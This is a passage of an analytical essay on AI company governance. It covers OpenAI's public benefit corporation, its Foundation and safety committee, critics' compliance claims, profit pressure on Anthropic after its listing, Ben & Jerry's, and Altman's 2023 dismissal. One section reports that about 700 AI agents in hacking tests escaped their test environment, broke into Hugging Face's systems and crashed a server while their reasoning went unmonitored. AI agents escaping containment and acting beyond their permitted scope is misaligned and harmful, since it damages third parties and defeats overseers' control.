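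The PBC must also follow the OpenAI Charter, a published statement of principles rather than a legal charter. It commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first, and to help that rival instead. Not For Private Gain welcomed the renewed promise but noted that it would be legally binding only if it were in the company's certificate of incorporation.

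On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission. Delaware law ordinarily requires a PBC's board to balance stockholders' financial interests with other interests, but OpenAI's directors cannot count stockholders' losses at all when they decide whether to delay a model for more testing.

**The Safety and Security Committee** belongs to the Foundation, not the PBC. It reviews how OpenAI develops and deploys models, and it can order extra precautions or halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. A contract between the Foundation and the PBC gives the committee the right to approve the PBC's actions on safety and security. The chair, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board, but he can attend all the PBC's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

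Most of the PBC's directors must be independent, meaning that they are not employees or managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. The PBC's own board decides which relationships are disqualifying. Within a year, the Foundation also had to have another director who, like Kolter, did not sit on the PBC's board.

The PBC must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Its senior staff must be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee twice a year. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a material cut in its Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. The notice gives the attorney general time to investigate at the Foundation's expense, but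 no power to veto the decision.

The Foundation can also give up its Class N stock if its board chooses to, so the structure can last only as long as the board wants to keep it. Giving up the stock would end the Foundation's power to appoint directors and would probably count as a change of control that requires notice.

### What the safety rule leaves out

For every decision that is not about safety or security, the PBC's directors balance interests in the ordinary way. Not For Private Gain criticises the inclusion of lobbying among these decisions. If a state proposed a law requiring developers to pay for outside safety tests, OpenAI's directors could not consider that cost when deciding whether to release a model, but they might consider it when deciding whether to oppose the law. Decisions about prices, advertising and spending on data centres also seem to fall outside the rule, at least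 when they raise no safety issue.

Rules for customers are harder to classify, because a decision to let a customer use a model for surveillance might be a safety issue or an ordinary commercial one. The contract that sets out the committee's approval right is not public, nor is the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's powers. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) said that OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security", and asked whether the committee had reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon.

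Even where the rule applies, it is better at keeping directors from acting for stockholders' financial benefit than at preventing decisions that happen to serve it. In his 2025 letter, Altman describes ChatGPT's usefulness to the public as one of the most direct ways OpenAI fulfils its mission. A director who believes this can vote for an early release without considering stockholders. The rule would still help a director who wanted to delay, because colleagues could not object that investors would lose money.

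### Whether the control is real

When the attorneys general accepted the plan, Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, told the Associated Press that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. Public Citizen had already argued in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI as a whole had functioned as a for-profit company since at least November 2023.

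The critics' best evidence is the overlap between the two boards. In early September 2026 the Foundation had ten directors, and all but Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. The people with the power to dismiss the PBC's directors were therefore mostly PBC directors themselves. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise Not For Private Gain, told Obsolete that the overlap significantly undermined the power to hire and fire.

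If those directors are mainly loyal to the business, the Foundation's special stock protects them from large investors such as Microsoft but does little for the mission. Not For Private Gain cites a February 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI was considering such powers as a defence against a hostile takeover. Anthropic's founder share has a similar effect, although Anthropic openly gives that power to its founders.

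OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to "avoid fragmented governance" and keep the mission and commercial success aligned. Two boards with different members might well struggle to run a company that makes difficult decisions every week, but a nonprofit board that never disagrees with the business provides little oversight. OpenAI's directors must attend annual training on the duties they owe to each organisation, which is a modest remedy for a conflict of interest. Todor Markov, another former employee, considers the Foundation directors' legal duty to the mission a better remedy because the attorneys general can enforce it.

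Directors' business ties add to the problem. Not For Private Gain says six of the ten directors have commercial links to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major customer. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, lead the banks Nubank and BNY, which are also customers. None of them works for OpenAI, so they can count as independent if the PBC's board decides these links do not compromise their judgment.

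The attorneys general thought the concessions they had won from OpenAI dealt with the main danger. Kathy Jennings of Delaware said OpenAI had committed to a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security". Rob Bonta of California said in his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions ensured OpenAI would prioritise safety.

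There is now some evidence against Weissman's strongest claim. In May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Kolter testified that his committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said it had met no pushback. The nonprofit's board had also briefly dismissed Altman in 2023. So "illusory" goes too far, but without knowing which models the committee delayed, or for how long, it is hard to tell whether it has ever made OpenAI give up much money.

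### What Not For Private Gain alleged in September 2026

Nearly a year after the recapitalisation, Not For Private Gain checked OpenAI's record against each of the 20 commitments. It rated 13 as met or presumably met, and four as partly met, uncertain or not yet due. It rated the other three as "potentially noncompliant", but did not claim to have proved a breach. Those three were the safety rule, the supply of staff and resources to the Foundation, and the requirement for a mostly independent board.

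Its concern about the safety rule comes mainly from an attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when about 700 AI agents escaped their test environment and broke into the platform's systems. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping them "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed testing three days later. It later acknowledged that it had not monitored the models' reasoning during these tests.

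These events suggest poor judgment, but they do not show that directors put stockholders first, or even that the decisions reached them. Not For Private Gain concedes that it does not know whether the committee heard about the earlier escapes. The attack also exposed a practical weakness in the committee's best-known power, which is to halt a model's release, because these agents did their damage before any release. To prevent that damage, the committee would have had to examine OpenAI's internal testing closely, which is difficult for part-time directors.

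Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had any dedicated staff. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires only in March 2026 and still had no chief executive. Taylor testified during the Musk trial that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about who does safety research, so he was not denying the Foundation's oversight role, but the description is odd for a body whose committee can stop the company's products.

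The update also criticises OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for deciding whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI had not revised the framework since April 2025, so it did not mention the committee's power to halt a release. In it, OpenAI also promised further safeguards before any model reached a "critical" level of capability, yet placed its Astra model at that level for hacking on 1 September without having added them. OpenAI had said in August that it would update the framework, and had paused some work on Astra in the meantime.

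OpenAI has since resolved one of the complaints. On 9 September it appointed Paul Christiano, one of Anthropic's original trustees, to the Foundation's board and the safety committee, but not to the PBC's board. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreement, accepts that this met the requirement for a second separate director about six weeks before the deadline, but objects that nine of the 11 directors still sat on both boards. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His expertise strengthens the committee but does not replace full-time staff.

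Not For Private Gain wanted OpenAI to answer its other questions in the first annual report on its mission, which was due around the end of October. Those questions included what the committee knew before the attack, what resources it has, and whether it would keep its powers after a stock market listing.

California made a more serious accusation on 16 November, when Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack. He called the attack the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and promised tighter controls on its agents and more isolated test environments. A year before the lawsuit, Bonta had said that his agreement with OpenAI would ensure that safety came first. His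 claims in the lawsuit remain allegations.

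## The case that profit pressure wins anyway

The theory of amoral drift holds that a mission-bound company can gradually move towards maximising profit without any director setting out to abandon the mission. It could explain how OpenAI could have put growth ahead of safety, as Bonta's lawsuit alleges it did. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* chapter, predicts this drift at both OpenAI and Anthropic. It argues that the two companies protected themselves against stockholders but not against employees and suppliers, who also want profit.

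### How a mission drifts

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* takes the term "amoral drift" from a 2017 paper by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. It credits Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School with first applying the term to AI companies, in 2023.

Hart and Zingales wrote about companies with many small stockholders. Suppose a bidder plans to buy a clean manufacturer and save money by polluting, and so offers a high price. A stockholder may dislike pollution, but her few shares will not decide the takeover, so she feels little responsibility and takes the money. Directors who foresee this have the company pollute first, so that no bidder can promise higher profits. Many directors also believe they have a duty to maximise stockholder value, a belief Hart and Zingales consider mistaken.

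Their remedies all take power away from ordinary stockholders, for example through shares with unequal votes or a board like a charity's. Anthropic and OpenAI have both used versions of these. The Harvard chapter argues that this leaves the bigger danger untouched:

1. A startup needs scarce engineers and computing power, but it has little cash and banks rarely lend to it.
2. It therefore pays employees partly in stock, and takes suppliers on as investors.
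3. Owning stock changes what these people want. An employee with only a salary prefers a stable company, because a failed gamble could cost him his job and a successful one earns him nothing. An employee with stock shares in the gains and will accept more risk.
4. The company cannot operate without them, so they can get their way by threatening to leave or to withhold supplies. They do not need a stockholder vote.
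5. A trust or a nonprofit parent restrains stockholders' votes, so it does nothing to offset this pressure.

The chapter uses the term "superstakeholders" for employees, suppliers and others who are not ordinary stockholders but have a large stake in the company's future profits. Its main evidence is Sam Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023, but the chapter acknowledges that its account of what happened there is speculative. The argument also depends on superstakeholders wanting roughly the same thing and caring more about their stakes than about the mission.

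### What Anthropic earns and owes

The chapter appeared when both companies were private and published few figures. Anthropic's listing makes it possible to quantify the pressure. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that the offering raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, and that trading opened at $111.50, which valued the company at around $2 trillion. Anthropic raised another $26 billion in a private sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

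The table gives Anthropic's main figures. Most come from its prospectus, as amended on 2 November and described in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) and Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The 2026 results are unaudited. The cash figure is Mowshowitz's, from the October version of the prospectus.

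| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue, January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion |
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion |
| Operating loss, July to September 2026 | $567 million |
| Net loss, January to September 2026 | $104 billion |
| Spending commitments, almost all for computing | $895.4 billion |
| Part of those commitments due within 12 months | $70 billion |
| Cash before the listing | About $131 billion |

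About $94 billion of the net loss is an accounting charge. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that convert into stock, and had to record a loss as the stock rose in value. The third-quarter operating loss includes $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

The commitments are more significant. Third-quarter revenue averaged $5.65 billion a month, so the $70 billion due within a year equals about 12.4 months of revenue at that rate, which would leave nothing for salaries or other expenses. But Anthropic's revenue grew 47% between the second and third quarters. If it grew by only 10% a quarter from here, revenue would total about $87 billion over the year, and the commitments would take about four-fifths of it.

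Nobody can do the same calculation for OpenAI, because it filed for its listing confidentially and has not published its prospectus. Its public figures are reported and unaudited. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* put OpenAI's valuation at around $852 billion in May 2026. Its largest known building plan, Stargate, would cost $500 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026), but OpenAI expects to share the cost with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX.

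### Employees with stock

Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of equity, according to NPR, an average of nearly $44 million each. If that total includes the seven founders, whose stakes are worth more than $20 billion each, the average for everyone else is at most about $17 million. If two more months of safety testing lowered the share price by 5%, an employee with $17 million of stock would lose $850,000 on paper, a loss that someone paid only a salary would not face.

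Employees can object to the delay, demand more pay or accept a rival's offer, and a board that expects this may drop the delay before anyone resigns. According to the Harvard chapter, AI developers have unusual leverage because they can easily find other jobs. OpenAI's staff had a lot to lose when they threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft. Within a few months of his return, they could sell stock at an $80 billion company valuation, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

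A listing could weaken this pressure or strengthen it. Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, and the more they sell, the less the next launch matters to them. But those who hold on to their stock can now check its price every day. Those who sell enough to retire may be harder to keep, so the company may have to offer them more stock.

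### Suppliers who are also investors

Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic, supply much of its computing power, resell its models and compete with it. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) found that 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through their cloud services, which kept roughly 16 cents of every dollar.

The Anthropic stock that its suppliers hold generally carries no vote, but they can apply pressure in other ways. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing power in the third quarter, at a much higher price than it pays under its long contracts. When demand exceeds supply, a supplier can raise its prices or offer its next block of capacity to whichever developer is growing fastest. AMD, a chip maker, gains from Anthropic's growth as both an investor and a supplier, because it agreed to buy up to $5 billion of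 Anthropic's stock and to supply computing capacity expected to be worth more than $20 billion.

Long contracts limit this leverage. Anthropic has about $161 billion of equipment leases connected with Broadcom, another chip company, and neither side can cancel them unless the other defaults. Broadcom therefore cannot credibly threaten to cut off that equipment if Anthropic delays a model. Suppliers have more power when Anthropic needs extra capacity or a contract is about to end.

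Suppliers also have conflicting interests. If Anthropic held back a model for six months, Google would lose as an investor but might gain as a rival. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that its partners' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. That is a business risk, but it also weakens the chapter's account of investors and suppliers all pushing for faster growth.

### Large customers

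Customers can press a developer in much the same way as stockholders. Sacra, a research firm, calculates that the roughly 11,900 customers who each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September provided 74% of Anthropic's revenue. About 250 of them brought in at least $10 million each. According to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Updated S-1* (2026), a partisan blog post about a *Wall Street Journal* report, two customers accounted for 20% of revenue in the first half of 2026, and many large buyers had no long-term contract.

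A customer that supplied a tenth of third-quarter revenue would have paid about $1.7 billion, or three times that quarter's operating loss. It is unlikely to ask outright for a less safe model, but it might ask for an earlier release, a lower price or an exception to a rule that blocks its project. A sales team would find each request hard to refuse.

The complaint about price has the best evidence. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, described the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models as "existential". If Anthropic had to match those prices, it would have less money for testing. It seems to be coping so far. In September it cut the cost per task of its Opus model by about 40%, and it told investors that it had preserved its margins.

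### Fixed commitments and the next funding round

A company that delays a product can normally save some money by buying fewer supplies, but Anthropic often cannot. Reuters found that about 80% of the $518 billion Anthropic had committed by September was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. If Anthropic uses less of Google's computing power than it promised, it must pay Google the difference.

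Anthropic could spend $84.5 billion with xAI, but it can cancel most of that at 90 days' notice. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) adds that some other agreements are conditional, so the final bill could be lower.

Even so, Anthropic can afford a short delay. At the third-quarter rate, its revenue over two months is about $11.3 billion. If holding back a model cost it a quarter of that, the loss would be $2.8 billion. The public offering alone brought in about $79.4 billion after selling stockholders took their share, so the company should have at least $200 billion in cash.

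A long pause would be much harder. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the equipment. That is about one and a half times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. The company can pay those bills only if its revenue keeps growing or investors provide more money.

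Investors can therefore apply pressure by declining to invest. OpenAI's investors did something close to this in 2024, when they made their $6.6 billion conditional on OpenAI ending its profit caps. This is stronger evidence for profit pressure than Altman's reinstatement, because the investors put their demand in writing and OpenAI later met it.

Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 and $65 billion in May, before its listing. Now that it is public, its share price affects how easily it can raise more. To raise $50 billion at $83 a share, it would have to issue about 600 million new shares. At $60, it would have to issue more than 830 million, and existing stockholders would own a smaller part of the company than at $83.

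The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that Anthropic will spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars. Mowshowitz calls the company profitable, citing positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. Both can be true because most of the computing bills have yet to arrive.

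Investors have not obviously paid less for Anthropic's shares because of its mission. Before the listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for stock in a public benefit corporation, but the shares sold above the expected range of $70 to $78. Investors may be happy to pay for the mission, or may expect it to cost them very little.

### Why only profit-maximisers might survive

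Profit pressure could also win by selection, even if no company changes how it behaves. *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance* (2024), the Nonlinear Library's audio version of an Effective Altruism Forum post, makes this argument under the heading "Only Profit-Maximizers Stay At The Frontier". Investors and computing suppliers have to justify enormous spending, so they back the developers that promise the highest returns. A developer that holds back gets less money and computing power, trains weaker models and loses customers. Eventually, only companies that behaved like profit-maximisers remain at the frontier, however sincere the others were.

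Anthropic's own plans fit this argument. In September 2026 Dario Amodei urged the whole industry to slow down, writing that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus shows that the company will not slow down alone. Its core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to rivals if this fails.

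But the term "profit-maximiser" is too loose. Anthropic was still making an operating loss when it became one of the world's most valuable companies, so a developer can stay at the frontier without current profit. It needs money and chips, which it can get by promising growth, by attracting investors who share its mission or, like Google DeepMind, by belonging to a rich parent company.

The selection argument also depends on how much caution sets a developer back. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received $16.3 billion from customers and spent $2.4 billion running its models for them. A company with margins like that can spend heavily on safety and still grow. The argument is much stronger for a developer that stops for a year while its rivals continue than for one that spends an extra month on testing.

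OpenAI and Anthropic have both stayed at the frontier with unusual structures, which seems to count against the argument that profit pressure wins. Its supporters can reply that the companies survived because those structures rarely constrained them. But if every company that survives is counted as a profit-maximiser, no evidence could disprove the argument. A fair test would be to look for a company that gave up a lot of money for safety and see whether it stayed at the frontier.

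### Needing revenue is different from having to maximise profit

A charity hospital has to pay its nurses, so it is under pressure to earn money. Once it has paid its bills, it can treat patients who will never pay. Directors with a duty to maximise returns would have to keep looking for more profit even after the bills were paid.

A charter can release directors from a duty to maximise profit, but the company still needs money to operate. That duty and that need are easy to confuse in this debate. OpenAI's original nonprofit board had no duty to increase profits, yet it depended on Microsoft's money and servers. Anthropic's directors may forgo profit, but their company also has to pay for computing.

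In *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters*, Berkeley law professor Eldar makes a related distinction between a for-profit company that pursues a social goal and one that mainly earns income for its nonprofit owner. Eldar thinks Anthropic has kept a stronger focus on its mission but given up some strategic flexibility to do so.

A company partly decides how much revenue it needs. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had $54.6 billion of non-cancellable computing commitments. Less than a year later, its total commitments were $895.4 billion. The larger figure includes more types of contract, so the two are not strictly comparable, but the increase is still very large. Anthropic argues that it has to buy so much because computing power is becoming the main limit on AI development.

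It may be right, but every such contract makes a long pause more expensive. By the time safety researchers ask for one, the company may already have committed the money that would have paid for it. Directors who want to be able to stop later should therefore review computing contracts as carefully as they review a new model.

### Whether the founders can refuse

Anthropic's best answer to this argument is that its founders control most stockholder votes and the company has plenty of cash. Even with no revenue, $200 billion would cover nearly three years of commitments at next year's level. Amodei said at the listing that the money "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing", according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*.

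No bidder can buy Anthropic against the founders' wishes, so the directors do not have to raise profits to prevent a takeover. This answers Hart and Zingales well, but it answers the Harvard chapter less well, because votes cannot stop an engineer from resigning or make a supplier sell more chips.

Anthropic's founders must also be willing to refuse investors' demands for growth. NDTV's *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard* argues that they have a huge financial interest in growth and are likely to agree with each other too readily. It compares them with Mark Zuckerberg, who, after Facebook went public, used its mission of connecting people to justify changes that kept users scrolling. Zuckerberg had enough voting control to tell investors to accept lower growth, but if the column is right about his motives, he chose not to.

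Tallarita is more worried about an alliance inside the company. He told NPR that if the trustees wanted to delay an advanced model for a couple of months, the founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights". He had earlier discussed the listing in *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026), a podcast about what would make a safety commitment last when it conflicts with profit.

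NPR reports that dissolving the trust would require the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote of stockholders with voting rights. This is stricter than Mowshowitz's account suggests, because any one founder could block it. But if the founder share counts towards that majority, the seven founders could dissolve the trust without anyone else's agreement. Tallarita's concern is reasonable either way.

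Law professor Ann Lipton said that Anthropic's trust and founders hold the real power, so the question is whether people trust them to balance society's interests (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*).

### Whether safety pays

If customers pay more for safe models, profit and the mission align. Anthropic's founders have long believed that the two do. *Meet the father of Claude*, from the investment site InterCapital, claims that the company's legal structure and safety research have made it the default choice for customers in finance, law, defence and healthcare.

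InterCapital does not show that these customers chose Anthropic for its safety rather than its models' performance. A bank has good reason to pay for a model that will not leak account details or invent legal advice, because the bank itself would suffer if it did. It has much less reason to pay extra for a lower chance that some other customer uses the model to design a weapon, because that harm would fall mostly on strangers. Anthropic gave this as its reason in 2023 for needing a trust.

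The argument is also awkward for Anthropic. If safety were always profitable, an ordinary profit-seeking company would provide it without a special structure, so Anthropic's trust matters only when safety costs more than it earns.

Anthropic also hopes that its success will lead rivals to copy its safety practices, an idea known as a "race to the top". Dubach doubts this in *Two Anthropics*, because rivals have less reason to copy Anthropic once it competes with them for revenue and contracts. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have adopted safety policies similar to Anthropic's, but perhaps only because they face similar pressure from regulators. Dubach also notes that Amodei told Fortune that the company struggles to balance its mission with commercial pressure, which suggests that safety does not usually pay for itself.

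### Whether the mission attracts the right staff

A company known for its mission can hire people who would turn down a higher salary elsewhere. This partly answers the Harvard chapter, because such employees might threaten to leave if the company abandoned safety, and that threat would protect the mission.

How far this works depends on who joins, and Anthropic's workforce is changing quickly. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), headcount grew by about 170% in the year to September. That implies Anthropic had roughly 2,000 employees a year earlier, so at least 3,300 of its current 5,300 joined during a year in which its valuation rose enormously. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes tension between employees who believe in the mission and those who hope to profit from the listing. An employee can be both, and may not know which matters more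 to her until a delay threatens the share price.

### Paying people to care about safety

The Harvard chapter suggests tying superstakeholders' rewards to safety. A company could give employees more shares if it met safety goals over, say, three years, and fewer if it had serious accidents. But someone would have to measure safety honestly, and according to the chapter, an outside body such as Anthropic's trust would be the most trustworthy choice. The scheme would also miss dangers that take longer than three years to appear, and few engineers would accept a job that made them wait ten years for their shares.

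Another option is to raise money through unusual kinds of debt and pay people in cash instead of stock. One kind of bond does not have to be repaid if the company meets its social goals. Another pays a low interest rate but converts to stock if the company abandons its mission. With either bond, drifting from the mission loses existing stockholders money, so they have a reason to oppose it.

The chapter's main objection is that few people would buy such debt, especially since a private startup can raise money only from wealthy individuals and institutions. That limit no longer applies to Anthropic, which can now sell securities to the general public. But it would still need to find investors willing to earn less when the company behaves well, and enough of them to make a difference to commitments of nearly $900 billion.

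## The case that mission guardians can backfire

Profit pressure may stop mission guardians from doing anything that costs much money. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) accept this danger but argue that guardians may also do too much, hurting investors and defeating their own mission.

### Why guardians might do too much

Stockholders can replace an ordinary board, and they can roughly judge the company's performance by its profits. Benefit to humanity has no comparable measure, so a company cannot tie guardians' pay to it. If the guardians also choose their own successors, nobody can replace them for doing badly. Fried and Reiter, both at Harvard Law School, call such people "agents without principals". In Stokel-Walker's *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026), law scholar Kevin Frazier calls Anthropic's trust "a gamble of sorts on the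 character of those individuals".

Guardians are expected to give up some profit, so a loss to investors does not by itself mean they have failed. Fried and Reiter reserve the term "double trouble" for cases where guardians harm or endanger investors and also bring about the opposite of what they wanted.

They know of only three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission could sharply conflict with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They leave out Patagonia and Bosch, which have no outside investors of this kind. They also leave out Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk, because the charities that control them need profits to fund their work. They think Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI have already suffered double trouble.

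### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded their ice cream company in Vermont in 1978 and used it to support progressive causes. By 1999 its stock had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, and in 2000 the consumer goods company Unilever bought it.

To secure the deal, Unilever agreed to an unusual board with 11 seats. Unilever filled two, and independent directors held the other nine. The independent directors chose their own successors, and only they could dismiss one another. The board was primarily responsible for the social mission and the integrity of the brand, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations.

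This worked for two decades without a public fight. The board says Unilever dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory in 2008 because the board objected.

The fight was about Israel. Since the late 1980s Avi Zinger had held a licence to make and sell the ice cream in Israel and in territories it controls beyond its 1967 borders. In July 2020 the board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements. But Israeli law forbids companies from refusing customers because of where they live, so Zinger could not simply stop selling there.

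On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive also promised that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", and the board publicly objected that it had not agreed to this.

At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Fried and Reiter say Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion over a very short period, while Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, says it fell by $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. Unilever also published disappointing results that July, so neither figure measures the cost of the boycott alone.

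The lawsuits then went badly for the directors:

- Zinger sued both companies. In June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. He no longer needed anyone to renew his licence.
- The board sued Unilever in July 2022 over this transfer and settled in December. Unilever kept the deal with Zinger but promised $5 million to human rights groups and agreed to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers.
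- In November 2024 the board sued again, alleging that Unilever had blocked the donations and suppressed its statements about Israel. Unilever denied the claims.

In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. The new parent imposed a nine-year term limit that forced out Mittal and two other independent directors, and the rest resigned rather than sign its code of conduct. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court for permission to challenge these changes.

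Fried and Reiter are right that the directors wanted to end the sales but instead made them permanent. The almond contract and the donations helped the directors' cause, but these gains were small by comparison. Fried discloses that he gave expert evidence in a private arbitration linked to a dispute the paper covers.

It is less clear whether the guardians' independence caused the failure. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024) instead blames the parent company, arguing that a subsidiary with a social purpose is dangerously exposed when its parent has different motives and nobody to check it. The directors could announce a boycott, but Unilever controlled the operations and could undo it. So the case may be a warning against giving guardians the power to challenge a parent company without the power to enforce their decisions.

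### How OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors had much more legal power. In November 2023 they controlled the nonprofit and, through it, the company that ran the business, and they had no duty to increase investors' profits. OpenAI had told investors that it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

The board had six members: Altman, its chair Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. On 17 November, in a video call without Brockman, the other four told Altman they were removing him as chief executive and director. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman left in protest.

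Microsoft owned 49% of the business but learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. It publicly promised to keep working with OpenAI while privately pressing for Altman's return. Thrive Capital and other investors campaigned for him too, and OpenAI's senior managers negotiated with the board. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company collapse. One director replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

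On 19 November the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team. The next day about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them at Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever both signed it, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

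The board gave in on 22 November. Altman returned as chief executive, every director except D'Angelo left, and two new directors joined. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman did not get his board seat back until March 2024.

### Whether safety was the reason

The directors accused Altman of a lack of candour and told staff that dismissing him was the only way to defend OpenAI's mission. It is disputed whether they acted because they thought he was making OpenAI less safe.

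According to Stokel-Walker, an independent review found that the board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust rather than concern about AI safety. Press reports at the time of the dismissal had said directors worried that he was releasing products too quickly. He had also reportedly clashed with Toner over a research paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's.

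These accounts overlap more than they seem to. The board reportedly learned that OpenAI had released ChatGPT only afterwards. Directors who learn about a major product from outside the company have less reason to trust management, and they also can't check whether the product is safe. The review's finding is good evidence against the claim that the board had discovered a particular danger, but it doesn't rule out that the dispute was partly about safety oversight.

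Fried and Reiter concede that the directors may have had other reasons, perhaps even personal dislike, but say that double trouble followed regardless. That conclusion is hasty, because if the directors mainly wanted a chief executive they could trust, they failed to get one but did not necessarily make OpenAI less safe.

Their evidence that OpenAI became less safe is that researchers concerned about safety later left, including Sutskever and Murati, who both started competing companies. Another, Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024 and later joined Anthropic. TIME reported his complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman's dismissal may well have hastened some of these exits. But Murati had signed the letter demanding his return, and Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI years earlier without any boardroom crisis.

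The damage to investors, one half of the double trouble, is also uncertain. They spent several days at risk of losing nearly everything, but Altman's return prevented it.

People who worry about superstakeholders, such as employees with valuable stock, draw the opposite lesson from the same five days. They think the guardians were too weak to enforce an unpopular decision. Both readings can be true: the directors went further than their support allowed, and afterwards the people with money at stake had more influence than before.

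### The case for an override clause

Fried and Reiter prefer guardians whom stockholders can remove through an override clause, or "kill switch", because the threat of removal alone should prevent most disasters. Fried told Gioino that guardians would hold back because "they don't want to be thrown out", though they could still push the company some way towards its mission.

The override clause would also have given OpenAI's investors a more orderly way to reverse the board's decision. They had no vote that could restore Altman, so the outcome depended on whether nearly all the staff would quit. With the clause, investors could have voted on whether to keep the directors while the company kept operating. Altman would probably still have won, but with less risk of destroying OpenAI.

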